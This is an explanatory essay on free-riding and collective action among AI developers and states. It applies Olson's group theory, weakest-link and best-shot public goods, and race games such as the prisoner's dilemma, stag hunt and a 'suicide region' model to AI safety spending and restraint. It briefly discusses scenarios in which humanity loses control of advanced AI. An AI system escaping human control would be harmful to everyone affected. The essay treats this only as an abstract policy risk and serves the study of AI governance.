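# Free-riding and collective action problems among states and firms developing AI

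## Public goods, free-riding and Olson's theory of groups

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. States and firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can free-ride on one another because making AI safe benefits many others besides those who pay for it. If one company finds a reliable way to keep an advanced AI system under human control and publishes it, everyone is safer, including rival companies and countries that spent nothing. Each developer and each government therefore has some reason to leave the expense to somebody else. If they all do so, they may face a collective action problem, in which each actor's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than acting together would.

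The actors differ enormously in size. A handful of frontier developers, meaning firms or state projects that build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, do the riskiest work. Most of them are in the United States or China, which makes those two governments the most important ones. There are also many smaller firms, and many states that build no frontier models but would still suffer if one caused a disaster. Any of these actors could contribute safety effort, which means anything costly that lowers the risk from advanced AI, including research, testing, security and restraint (developing or releasing AI more slowly than one could). In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the economist's idea of a public good helps in thinking about AI safety. The idea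 is much older than AI and is easier to explain with a simpler example.

### A lamp on a dark lane

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. A street lamp on a private lane is an example, because it lights the way for every household, whether or not that household paid for it, and one person's use of the light leaves just as much for others. National defence and clean air are also public goods.

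Each household can reason that it will have light anyway if the neighbours pay for a lamp, and that its own money won't buy one if they don't, so it does better to keep it either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this reasoning applies when what a member receives depends mainly on what the others give, the member gives up more by contributing than it gets back from its own contribution, and its decision has little effect on what the others do. Two or three households may then pay for a lamp that the rest enjoy, or there may be no lamp at all. In the second case there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding, since there is nothing to free-ride on. Members can also contribute through restraint instead of money. People who limit their pollution contribute to clean air, much as a developer that exercises restraint contributes to safety.

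David Hume described the free-rider problem in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project fails if either drops out. A thousand people never could, he argued, because each would try to "lay the whole burden on others". Paul Samuelson gave the modern economic definition of a public good in 1954, in a theory two and a half pages long (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). The American economist Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length treatment of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

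Political scientists and sociologists of the time commonly assumed that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. Olson thought this did not follow from people being rational, and used competitive markets to show why. All the firms in an industry want a high price for their product, but each gains by selling more, and when they all sell more the price falls. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would get the same low price and have less to sell. Governments face the same difficulty with their citizens. Even with patriotism to draw on, no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

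Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* makes three predictions. Larger groups do worse than smaller ones at supplying themselves with public goods. Within small groups, the large members bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Very large groups supply nothing unless something other than the good itself induces their members to contribute.

### When one member will pay for everything

Let V be the total value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one particular member. That member will supply the good alone if

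F × V > C.

F × V is the member's own benefit, so the condition holds when one member's benefit exceeds the total cost. Dividing by V gives the form Olson preferred, F > C/V, which means the member's share of the benefit must exceed the ratio of the group's cost to the group's benefit.

Suppose the lamp costs 20 and is worth 100 to the lane as a whole, so C/V is one fifth. Any household that gets more than a fifth of the benefit will buy the lamp. If four households share the benefit equally, each gets 25, and any of them would gain 5 by paying for the lamp alone. If ten households share it equally, each gets only 10 and won't spend 20 to get it. Nobody buys the lamp, and together they forgo a net gain of 80.

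A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. As long as the ten households act separately, the dark lane is their only Nash equilibrium, because a household paying for a lamp would save 20 and lose at most 10 by stopping. With four households, there are four equilibria in which one household buys and the other three don't, one for each possible buyer. The payoffs don't determine which household that will be, so each might wait a while in the dark, hoping another will buy. Olson noticed this, so he wrote only of a "presumption" that the good will appear, though he doubted that everyone would keep making the same mistake permanently.

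The four-household lane also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. A household on the lane does better by refusing only if another household buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both as possible free-rider problems, which seems right, since three households still leave the fourth to pay.

### Why the group gets too little

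Most public goods can be supplied in varying amounts, but so far the households on the lane could choose only between one lamp and none. Suppose instead that they could put up several lamps, each costing 20 and adding less benefit than the one before.

| Lamp | Worth to the whole lane | Worth to a household with a 25% share | Worth to a household with a 40% share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
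| Second | 60 | 15 | 24 | 20 |
| Third | 30 | 7.5 | 12 | 20 |
| Fourth | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |

The social optimum is the level at which the cost of the last unit equals its combined benefit to everyone. Lamps cannot be divided, so here the optimum is to buy every lamp that is worth more to the households together than it costs, which gives three. A household that receives a quarter of the benefit stops after one, because it does not count the additional 45 that a second lamp would bring its neighbours.

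In Olson's notation, T is the amount of the good, V its value to the group, C its cost, and F one member's share of the value. A member acting alone stops buying where F × dV/dT = dC/dT, when its share of the benefit from a little more equals the cost of a little more. The social optimum is where dV/dT = dC/dT. A member with a quarter of the benefit therefore stops when another unit would still bring the group benefits worth four times its cost. The members' separate purchases don't add up to the optimal total, even though their shares add up to one, because each unit that one member buys also goes to all the others. Once the member with the largest share has bought what it wants, everyone else already has more than they would have bought for themselves.

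Inequality can therefore help a group provide a public good, but it also leaves the largest member paying a disproportionate share. If one household on the lane gets 40% of the benefit and six others get 10% each, the large household buys two lamps for 40, receives 64 in benefit and is 24 better off. The small households pay nothing and receive 16 each. Seven equal households would have bought no lamps, because each would have received only about 14 (a seventh of 100) from a first lamp costing 20. In the unequal group, the large household pays the whole cost for two fifths of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He suggested that it might explain who paid for the United Nations and for NATO, the military alliance he later studied with Richard Zeckhauser.

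The large household could threaten to buy no lamps unless the neighbours chip in, but if it carried out the threat it would lose 24 and each neighbour would lose 16, so the neighbours have little reason to believe it. Olson concedes in a footnote that the burden is usually split less unevenly in practice. A member that has spent heavily on the common good has less money left and becomes more careful with it, while those who got the good free are in effect richer and may want to add some of their own.

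Voluntary contributors reach the optimum only if each member pays the same share of the cost of each additional unit as it receives of the benefit. In the unequal lane, the large household would pay 8 towards each lamp and each small one would pay 2. All seven would want the third lamp, which is worth 12 to the large household and 3 to each small one, but none would want the fourth, which is worth 4 and 1. Under any other split, some member's cost exceeds its benefit before the group reaches the optimum, and that member stops paying. But each household would still prefer to leave quietly while the others kept to the arrangement, and whether it can get away with that depends on the kind of group it belongs to.

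### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by what happens when one member fails to contribute.

In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to supply some of it alone. The four equal households and the lane with the one large household are both privileged groups. Such a group does not need to organise, though it may want to, either to spread the cost or to get more of the good.

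In an intermediate group, no member would supply the good alone, but each member's contribution is noticed by the others. The ten equal households fit this description. If they agree to pay 2 each for the first lamp, each is 8 better off. If one stops paying, the bill for each of the other nine rises to 2.22, and they know who stopped. They may then refuse to continue, in which case every household, including the defector, loses its 8. A household that foresees this may keep paying, or it may gamble that the others will tolerate its defection. Olson thought that theory could not determine the outcome in general, but he claimed that an intermediate group gets none of the good without at least some tacit coordination.

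A latent group is so large that one member's contribution goes unnoticed. If a thousand households shared the lamp, with the same total benefit of 100, each would gain 0.1 for a payment of 0.02, which is still a fivefold return. But if one household dropped out, the others' bills would rise by only about 0.00002. Nobody would react to that, so no household has reason to fear a reaction if it stops paying. Even if all thousand want the lamp and agree about how to get it, each will do better by not paying. Unselfishness does not help much either, because someone who wanted to do good would find a place where the effort made a difference. Olson compares a member who contributes anyway to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

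Intermediate groups differ from latent ones in that their members notice each other's conduct, and the number of members is only a rough guide to whether they do. An organisation can make otherwise unnoticed contributions visible by publishing who has contributed. Size still works against a group because, as membership grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, any small subset becomes less likely to gain enough to provide the good by itself, and bringing members together to bargain becomes harder.

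The ten households failed where the four succeeded because the same total value of 100 was split among more of them. If the lamp had been worth 25 to each household regardless of group size, the total for ten would have been 250, F × V would still have been 25, and any one of them would still have bought it. The group would have fallen even further short of the optimum, however, because a fourth lamp would now be worth having and the lone buyer would still stop at one. Olson knew of this exception but dismissed it as "empirically trivial", reasonably guessing that the goods large groups want cost more than any single member stands to gain. Whether he was right is an empirical question, and the answer matters a good deal for whether adding AI developers makes safety worse.

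Olson's book also distinguishes between exclusive and inclusive groups, which matters for companies in particular. Firms trying to keep up the price of their product form an exclusive group. They want as few rivals as possible, because they compete for the same sales, and they need nearly every remaining firm to cooperate, since a single holdout can expand its output and take the gains for itself. Firms lobbying for a lower tax form an inclusive group, which welcomes anyone who joins and can usually manage without a few of them. Olson pointed out that the same firms can form either kind of group, depending on what they are after. Frontier developers are in this position because they compete for customers but share an interest in avoiding a disaster.

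### Selective incentives

If the good itself gives members of a latent group no reason to contribute, they need a selective incentive, which is a reward or penalty that depends on whether an actor contributes. Taxes work this way because the penalty for evasion falls only on the evader. A trade union wins higher wages for members and non-members alike, but it can reserve rewards such as discounted insurance for those who join.

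The incentive has to be worth more to the member than the contribution costs. If a household's share of the lamp's cost is 2, a fine of 1 for not paying won't change its decision, but a fine of 3 makes paying cheaper than not paying. The lamp's value to the household doesn't affect this comparison, because the household gets the light either way.

Olson counted social pressure as a selective incentive, since people can shun someone who doesn't contribute and be friendly to those who do. It works best where people know each other, so a large group can use it only if it is a federation of small ones, as when a national union relies on its local branches. Guilt also counts if only those who didn't contribute feel it. But Olson never uses moral motives in the book to explain why a group acted, partly because nobody can establish a person's real motives, and partly because a theory could not be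 tested if conscience could be used to explain away every failed prediction.

Penalties also take resources to enforce, because somebody has to watch for non-payers and punish them. A group whose members contributed voluntarily would save those resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes enforcement as the exchange of one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one. A government can make that exchange for the firms on its own territory, using its power to tax and fine. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so any penalty on a state must come from other states, each of which would rather leave the task to somebody else.

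## What kind of good AI safety effort is

Each street lamp adds light no matter who paid for it, but contributions to AI safety often combine differently. If two of three developers guard their models against theft and the third does not, a thief can still steal the third's model. If one developer discovers how to keep a certain kind of AI system under control and publishes the method, the other two add little by discovering it again. The temptation to free-ride differs between these cases, so it helps to treat AI safety as several goods rather than one.

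### Three ways contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this summation rule with two others. The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, and the supply of a best-shot good equals the largest. If three developers contribute 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the supply is 6 under summation, 1 under weakest-link and 3 under best-shot.

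To see how the incentives differ, suppose a unit of effort costs its supplier 5, and each developer values the first unit of the good at 10, the second at 6, the third at 4, the fourth at 3 and the fifth at 1.

| Rule | Level if each developer acts separately | Best level for the three together |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2 | 4 |
| Weakest-link | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Best-shot | 2, all from one developer | 4 |

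Under summation, some developer will pay 5 for the second unit, which is worth 6 to it, but none will pay 5 for a third, which is worth only 4 to each. The three developers together value the third unit at 12 and the fourth at 9, so they miss out on a net gain of 11 by stopping at two.

Free-riding leaves a developer worse off under the weakest-link rule. A developer that drops from two units to one lowers the level for itself as well, so it saves 5 but loses 6. But no developer gains by being the first to add a unit. Suppose all three supply one unit. Adding a second benefits a developer only if both of the others add one too, so it must be more than 83% sure that they both will. If it thinks each of them is 90% likely to do so, independently of the other, the chance that both will is 81%, and it stays at one unit.

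Under best-shot, one developer pays 10 for two units and has a net gain of 6, while the other two each gain 16 without paying. Neither of them can add to the first developer's units. If one of them valued a third unit at 6, it would buy that unit for 5 under summation, but under best-shot it would have to duplicate the first two units too, paying 15 for an added benefit of 6, so the level stays at two.

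Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse than usual for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. But their players chose in sequence, so the later ones knew what the earlier ones had done, while AI developers usually have to guess what their rivals have done.

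Weakest-link goods also become harder to supply when the actors differ. If one of the three developers valued the second unit at only 4, it would stop at one unit and keep the overall level there. The other two would each gain 1 from a second unit and the reluctant one would lose 1, so they could pay it a total of 1.5 and leave everyone better off. Something similar happened with smallpox, since no country could be permanently rid of the disease while it survived anywhere. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), reports that about $100 million in outside assistance helped poor countries eliminate smallpox, and that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Despite this return, voluntary contributions were meagre and the campaign nearly failed.

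Barrett organised *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around the same three rules. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) describes them as a spectrum, from goods that a single country can supply, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, to goods that every country must help supply.

### Sorting the kinds of safety effort

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to AI. They treat shared standards for assessing safety as a combined-effort good, basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link good, and breakthroughs in making systems robust as best-shot goods. Here is one way to sort five common kinds of effort along the same lines.

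| Safety effort | Closest rule | Private effect on the contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Best-shot for the discovery, weakest-link for its use | Rivals get the result free |
| Evaluation methods | Best-shot for inventing a test, weakest-link for running it | Better knowledge of its own product |
| Incident reports | Summation | Bad publicity, possible lawsuits |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest-link | Keeps rivals from copying its investment |
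| Restraint in training or release | Summation or weakest-link | Lost sales and a smaller lead |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Its discoveries resemble the polio vaccines, which Barrett uses to illustrate best-shot goods. An American charity funded the vaccine research to benefit Americans, and the whole world now uses the vaccines. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) applies the same logic in proposing a joint international project that would give safety researchers exceptional computing power and access to models. But an alignment technique, like a vaccine, only works if people use it. If the technique makes models slower or more expensive, every developer of a dangerous model must still choose to use it, so at that stage safety depends most on the least willing developer.

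Evaluation methods, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, follow the same two stages. They also work better if everyone uses the same ones, because the results are then comparable. That part of the problem resembles choosing a common language for pilots and air traffic controllers, since once most have adopted it, the rest want to follow.

Incident reports come closest to a good in which each contribution simply adds to the total, since each report of a failure lets other developers check their own systems for it. The developer that admits the failure bears the downside of disclosing it.

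A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting weights is a weakest-link good as long as a thief would be content with any of several similar models. It stops being one if a single model is far ahead of the rest, because the public benefit then depends mostly on guarding that model. Some developers publish their weights, so guarding a model no stronger than the best published one has little public benefit.

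Restraint is the hardest to classify. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the overall chance about 27%. If two of them cut their own chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 12%. Their care helps whatever the third does, much as under summation. But if the third developer's chance is 90%, the same care lowers the overall chance only from about 92% to 90%, and restraint is nearly a weakest-link good. People who disagree about whether one company's restraint is worthwhile may be disagreeing about how dangerous its least careful rival is. A developer that delays a release may also lose customers to a less careful one. Barrett notes a similar effect with pollution. When some countries cut it, their industries' costs rise and production shifts to countries that did not.

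A second dispute concerns work that makes AI both safer and more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They classify incident protocols, shutdown mechanisms and monitoring for harmful content as separable from capabilities, and alignment research and reliability improvements as entangled with them. They put evaluation frameworks in both categories, depending on how much sophisticated AI the evaluation needs. Firms have a commercial reason to do entangled work because it improves their products, but they also have a commercial reason to keep the results secret, and their governments may not want rival states to have them. Entanglement also lets firms describe ordinary product development as safety work.

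Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety, meaning freedom from AI catastrophes, is a public good even if firms can keep such results secret. The tools for producing safety may well be excludable, but a patented shutdown mechanism still protects bystanders. This seems right for catastrophes. It is less clear for some other things they consider under the same framework, such as human autonomy or a fair distribution of the capacity to develop AI, because people who agree that AI should not kill them may otherwise want quite different things from it. Anomaly similarly criticised Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and a ban on genetic enhancement, and warned against confusing what everyone actually wants with what a moral theory says is desirable.

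### What a firm can sell or must pay for

Developers can sell some kinds of AI safety like any other product feature. A bank will pay more for an AI system that doesn't leak its customers' data, and the developer can withhold that system from banks that don't pay. De Neufville (2021), in a summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, writes that individual and group interests are easiest to align for goods like this, which sellers can restrict to paying users and which one user can use without leaving less for others.

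Firms spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to people other than themselves and their customers. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm 10, earns it 6 in extra sales, saves it 2 in compensation, and prevents harm worth 20 to everyone else. The measure is worth 28 in total, but the firm gets only 8 of that, so it won't pay for the measure. If a court or regulator made the firm bear another 5 of the harm, the measure would be worth 13 to the firm, which would then adopt it.

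*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, examines whether the pressures that lead other industries to make safe products are strong enough for AI. Customers pay more for a product they can recognise as safer, and an unsafe product damages its maker's reputation. Liability law makes firms compensate people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. If markets worked well and everybody knew the expected harm from each product, firms would invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

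Askell and colleagues give several reasons why this may fail for AI:

- Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model before buying it, and waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn if an accident could be irreversible.
- Developers can't measure the risk well either. An overconfident developer invests too little, while a badly informed regulator may be too strict or too lenient.
- The victims may be neither the developer nor its customers. The damage may be more than any firm or insurer can pay, or so diffuse, like a general loss of trust in online sources, that nobody can trace it to one firm. Future generations can't sue.
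- Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, firms can move to another country, and rules may change more slowly than the technology.
- A sudden leap in capability could give one firm such an advantage that it no longer needed to worry much about customers or courts.

There was almost no AI-specific regulation when they wrote. The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, but all of these difficulties remain.

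Competition makes matters worse if being first is valuable. A firm that spends less on safety can move faster and improve its expected place in the race. That worsens its rivals' expected places, so they cut their safety spending too. They may all end up in roughly their original positions with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid this race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of failures.

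Their argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which they concede may not exist, because a firm that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also assume that firms care only about profit. They don't believe this, but chose it as a pessimistic assumption because other motives usually favour safety.

### When cooperation is rational

Askell and colleagues then reduce the problem to two firms, each of which can cooperate by developing responsibly or defect by failing to. A firm's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other firm cooperating. It should cooperate when

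p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

The left side is what it can expect from cooperating and the right side what it can expect from defecting. Each of the five quantities gives a factor that makes cooperation likelier:

- High trust: *p* is large, because each firm expects the other to cooperate.
- Shared upside: *a* is large, because both gain a lot from cooperating.
- Low exposure: *b* is not too bad, because a firm that cooperates alone loses little.
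- Low advantage: *c* is small, because a firm gains little by exploiting the other's cooperation.
- Shared downside: *d* is bad, because mutual defection hurts both.

The factors affect one another. A firm that lets outsiders check its safety work gives its rivals reason to trust it, and a law that fines careless developers lowers *c*, which also gives firms more reason to believe that their rivals will behave responsibly. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting false beliefs about AI risk and about rivals' intentions, joint research, more outside oversight, and rewards for meeting safety standards. They acknowledge that real firms cooperate by degrees and may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. But firms that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish past conduct, which a single-round model leaves out.

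### Three games

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews the research on AI and finds that the main distinction is whether individual interests diverge from the group's or converge with them. It adds that AI races are not necessarily dangerous and could bring useful systems sooner. Whether interests diverge depends on how each developer's four possible payoffs rank. In the tables below, each developer either restrains itself or races, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer named on the left.

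**Prisoner's dilemma (c > a > d > b)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so restraint is not rational in a single round, even between developers who trust each other. Both therefore race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. The third and fourth units of the summation good have the same structure, since each developer would rather the other provided them. AI development fits this game only if the advantage of a lead outweighs the extra danger that racing brings to the racer itself, and nobody can punish the racer enough to make restraint the better choice.

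Two RAND papers model competition between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. In the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other in equilibrium, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

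**Stag hunt (a > c ≥ d > b)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Only *c* has changed, from 4 to 2, but each developer now does best by doing what its rival does. A developer should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the benefit of mutual restraint rose from 3 to 5, that threshold would fall to 25%. Weakest-link goods produce this game because contributing is worthwhile only if the others contribute too.

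AI fits the stag hunt if a developer would rather hold back when its rival does, for instance because winning the race might kill the winner too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, and the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both argue that this describes a race to build AI far more capable than humans. They disagree with Abraham and colleagues partly about which choices are available. In the RAND model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, whereas in the essay both sides can decline to build it, and then nothing happens.

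In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs, while in a stag hunt it needs only enough verification for each side to be confident that the other will cooperate. Askell and colleagues point out that any solution to the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

**Chicken (c > a > b > d)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
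|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The payoffs here are those of the prisoner's dilemma, except that each side loses 1 if both race, so each developer wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. Best-shot goods create a similar waiting game, as on the lane with four equal households.

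AI development fits the game of chicken only if one side's restraint is enough to avert the worst outcome. That could be true if the main danger came from rushing in a close race, so that the race became much safer once either side dropped back. Trust would then work against safety, because a developer that convinces its rival it will slow down gives that rival a reason to race. With these payoffs, a developer should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do so.

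## Whether a shared risk of extinction makes the leaders act alone

The leading developers and governments may have too much to lose to wait for others to act. In Olson's terms, they would then be a privileged group, like the four equal households on the lane. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the United States and China would lose their entire populations, and a frontier developer would lose its business, staff and customers. Money saved on safety would not make up for these losses.

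### What a country should be willing to pay

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million. The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the US Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026).

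Multiplying the two gives about $4,850 trillion. That is more than anyone could pay and means little as the price of a whole nation, but the method suits small changes in risk. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $4.9 trillion to Americans alone, and cutting it by a hundredth of a point would be worth about $485 billion.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying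 in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

At $7 million per life, the lowest official value for 2021, that comes to $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit arrived at the end, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over five times the cost. Also using $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate raises that to over 20 times.

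The argument's weak point is its estimate of the risk reduction, which rests on judgement. Shulman and Thornley think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds compatible with present evidence. Also, most of the money would go to work on pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. But on their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 65,000. If it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, even a rich country of six million people would gain by paying for all of it.

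Governments have paid a great deal to reduce smaller risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Countries have somewhat more incentive to act alone in a pandemic, however, because closing schools and shops protects mainly their own people, whereas an alignment technique protects everyone.

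A privileged group also provides less of a good than would be optimal, as in the lane example. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, that cut is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so it would not pay for the measure alone. A coalition of countries that split the cost would gain more than it spent.

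### Why research passes the test and restraint can fail it

A firm with a 50% chance of winning a $2 trillion prize has a stake of $1 trillion. Prizes of this size are now plausible. The journalist Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

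A catastrophe would wipe out the firm's stake, so cutting the risk of one by a percentage point is worth $10 billion to it. If a $5 billion research programme would achieve that cut, the firm should pay for it, even though its rivals would get the results free. If slowing down would achieve the same cut but lower the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, it would cost the firm 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. That is ten times what the firm would gain. If the risk of catastrophe started at 10%, the slowdown would have to eliminate it for the firm to break even.

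The research costs $5 billion no matter who pays for it. Most of the $100 billion isn't a cost to the two firms together, because one firm gains the expected prize money that the other loses. If both slowed down equally, each would keep its 50% chance and gain from the lower risk, minus whatever the delay cost them. So a firm can have ample reason to fund research alone but almost none to slow down alone, even when slowing down would cost the group little.

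Governments can face the same problem even if they count every life. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States sees a 10% chance that humanity will lose control of the AI it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares only about its survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. Putting a higher value on survival doesn't change the decision, since both options endanger it.

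### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this reasoning into a model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, q the probability that it stays under control, D the damage to each side if it doesn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

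- Deploying first: q × V − (1 − q) × D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − q) × D

The expected damage, (1 − q) × D, appears in both lines because an uncontrolled AI harms both sides, whichever released it. It cancels out when a developer compares the two lines, so deploying first is better whenever q × V is greater than I. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

With V = 100, q = 80% and I = 10, the payoffs for two values of D are as follows.

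| Damage to each side (D) | Deploying first | Coming second | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 70 |

Deploying has a negative expected value in both rows, but coming second is worse by 70 in each, so doubling the damage does not change the comparison.

When D is 1,000, deploying first is better than coming second if V is above 12.5, but its expected value is positive only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where rivals race even though they expect to lose by it. When D is 2,000, the region extends to 512.5. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also find that competing firms may race even when doing so has negative value.

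Even without a rival, a developer would deploy too early, once V passed 262.5. A planner acting for both sides would wait until V passed 512.5, because it would count the damage to both sides. Competition lowers the developer's threshold to 12.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In the AGI model, a side that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

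The race gets worse when developers think they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer thinks it has an 80% chance of keeping control but its rival has a 70% chance, its loss from coming second is 300 instead of 200, and its gain from being first rises from 70 to 170. A larger D then strengthens the incentive to race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Someone who reasons this way sees winning as a contribution to safety, but if two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

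Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither side deploys and both get 0, which is far better than −130. Suppose that each side can either wait or deploy, and that if both deploy, each has an even chance of being first and so expects −165. The game is then a stag hunt. With D at 1,000, a side should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 21% likely to wait. With D at 2,000, that threshold falls to about 10%, so a worse catastrophe encourages restraint when both sides have the option to wait.

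Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is to be expected rather than deterred. There is a good argument for this if V keeps growing, because once V passes 262.5, either side would gain by deploying even if the other never did. Each side therefore prefers to deploy just before V reaches that point, and then just before its rival would. This reasoning repeats until the incentive to go first extends back to V = 12.5.

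This unravelling depends on how the two sides use the time. If safety research raised q to 99% while they waited, the suicide region would shrink to values of V between about 10 and 20. Sharing the prize would also help. If the loser's share is S, the threshold for deploying first becomes I/((1 − 2S) × q), which rises without limit as S approaches one half, because neither side then gains anything by beating the other.

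### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions imply a state would face three dangers before it could win the race.

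Racing to develop AI risks war, because a state that expects its rival's project to neutralise its nuclear weapons has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is complete. A racing state can avoid an attack only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know how far its project has advanced, or still expect to win. If they don't understand the stakes, they aren't racing, and there was no need to race against them. A project of that size is unlikely to stay hidden. If they still expect to win, the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

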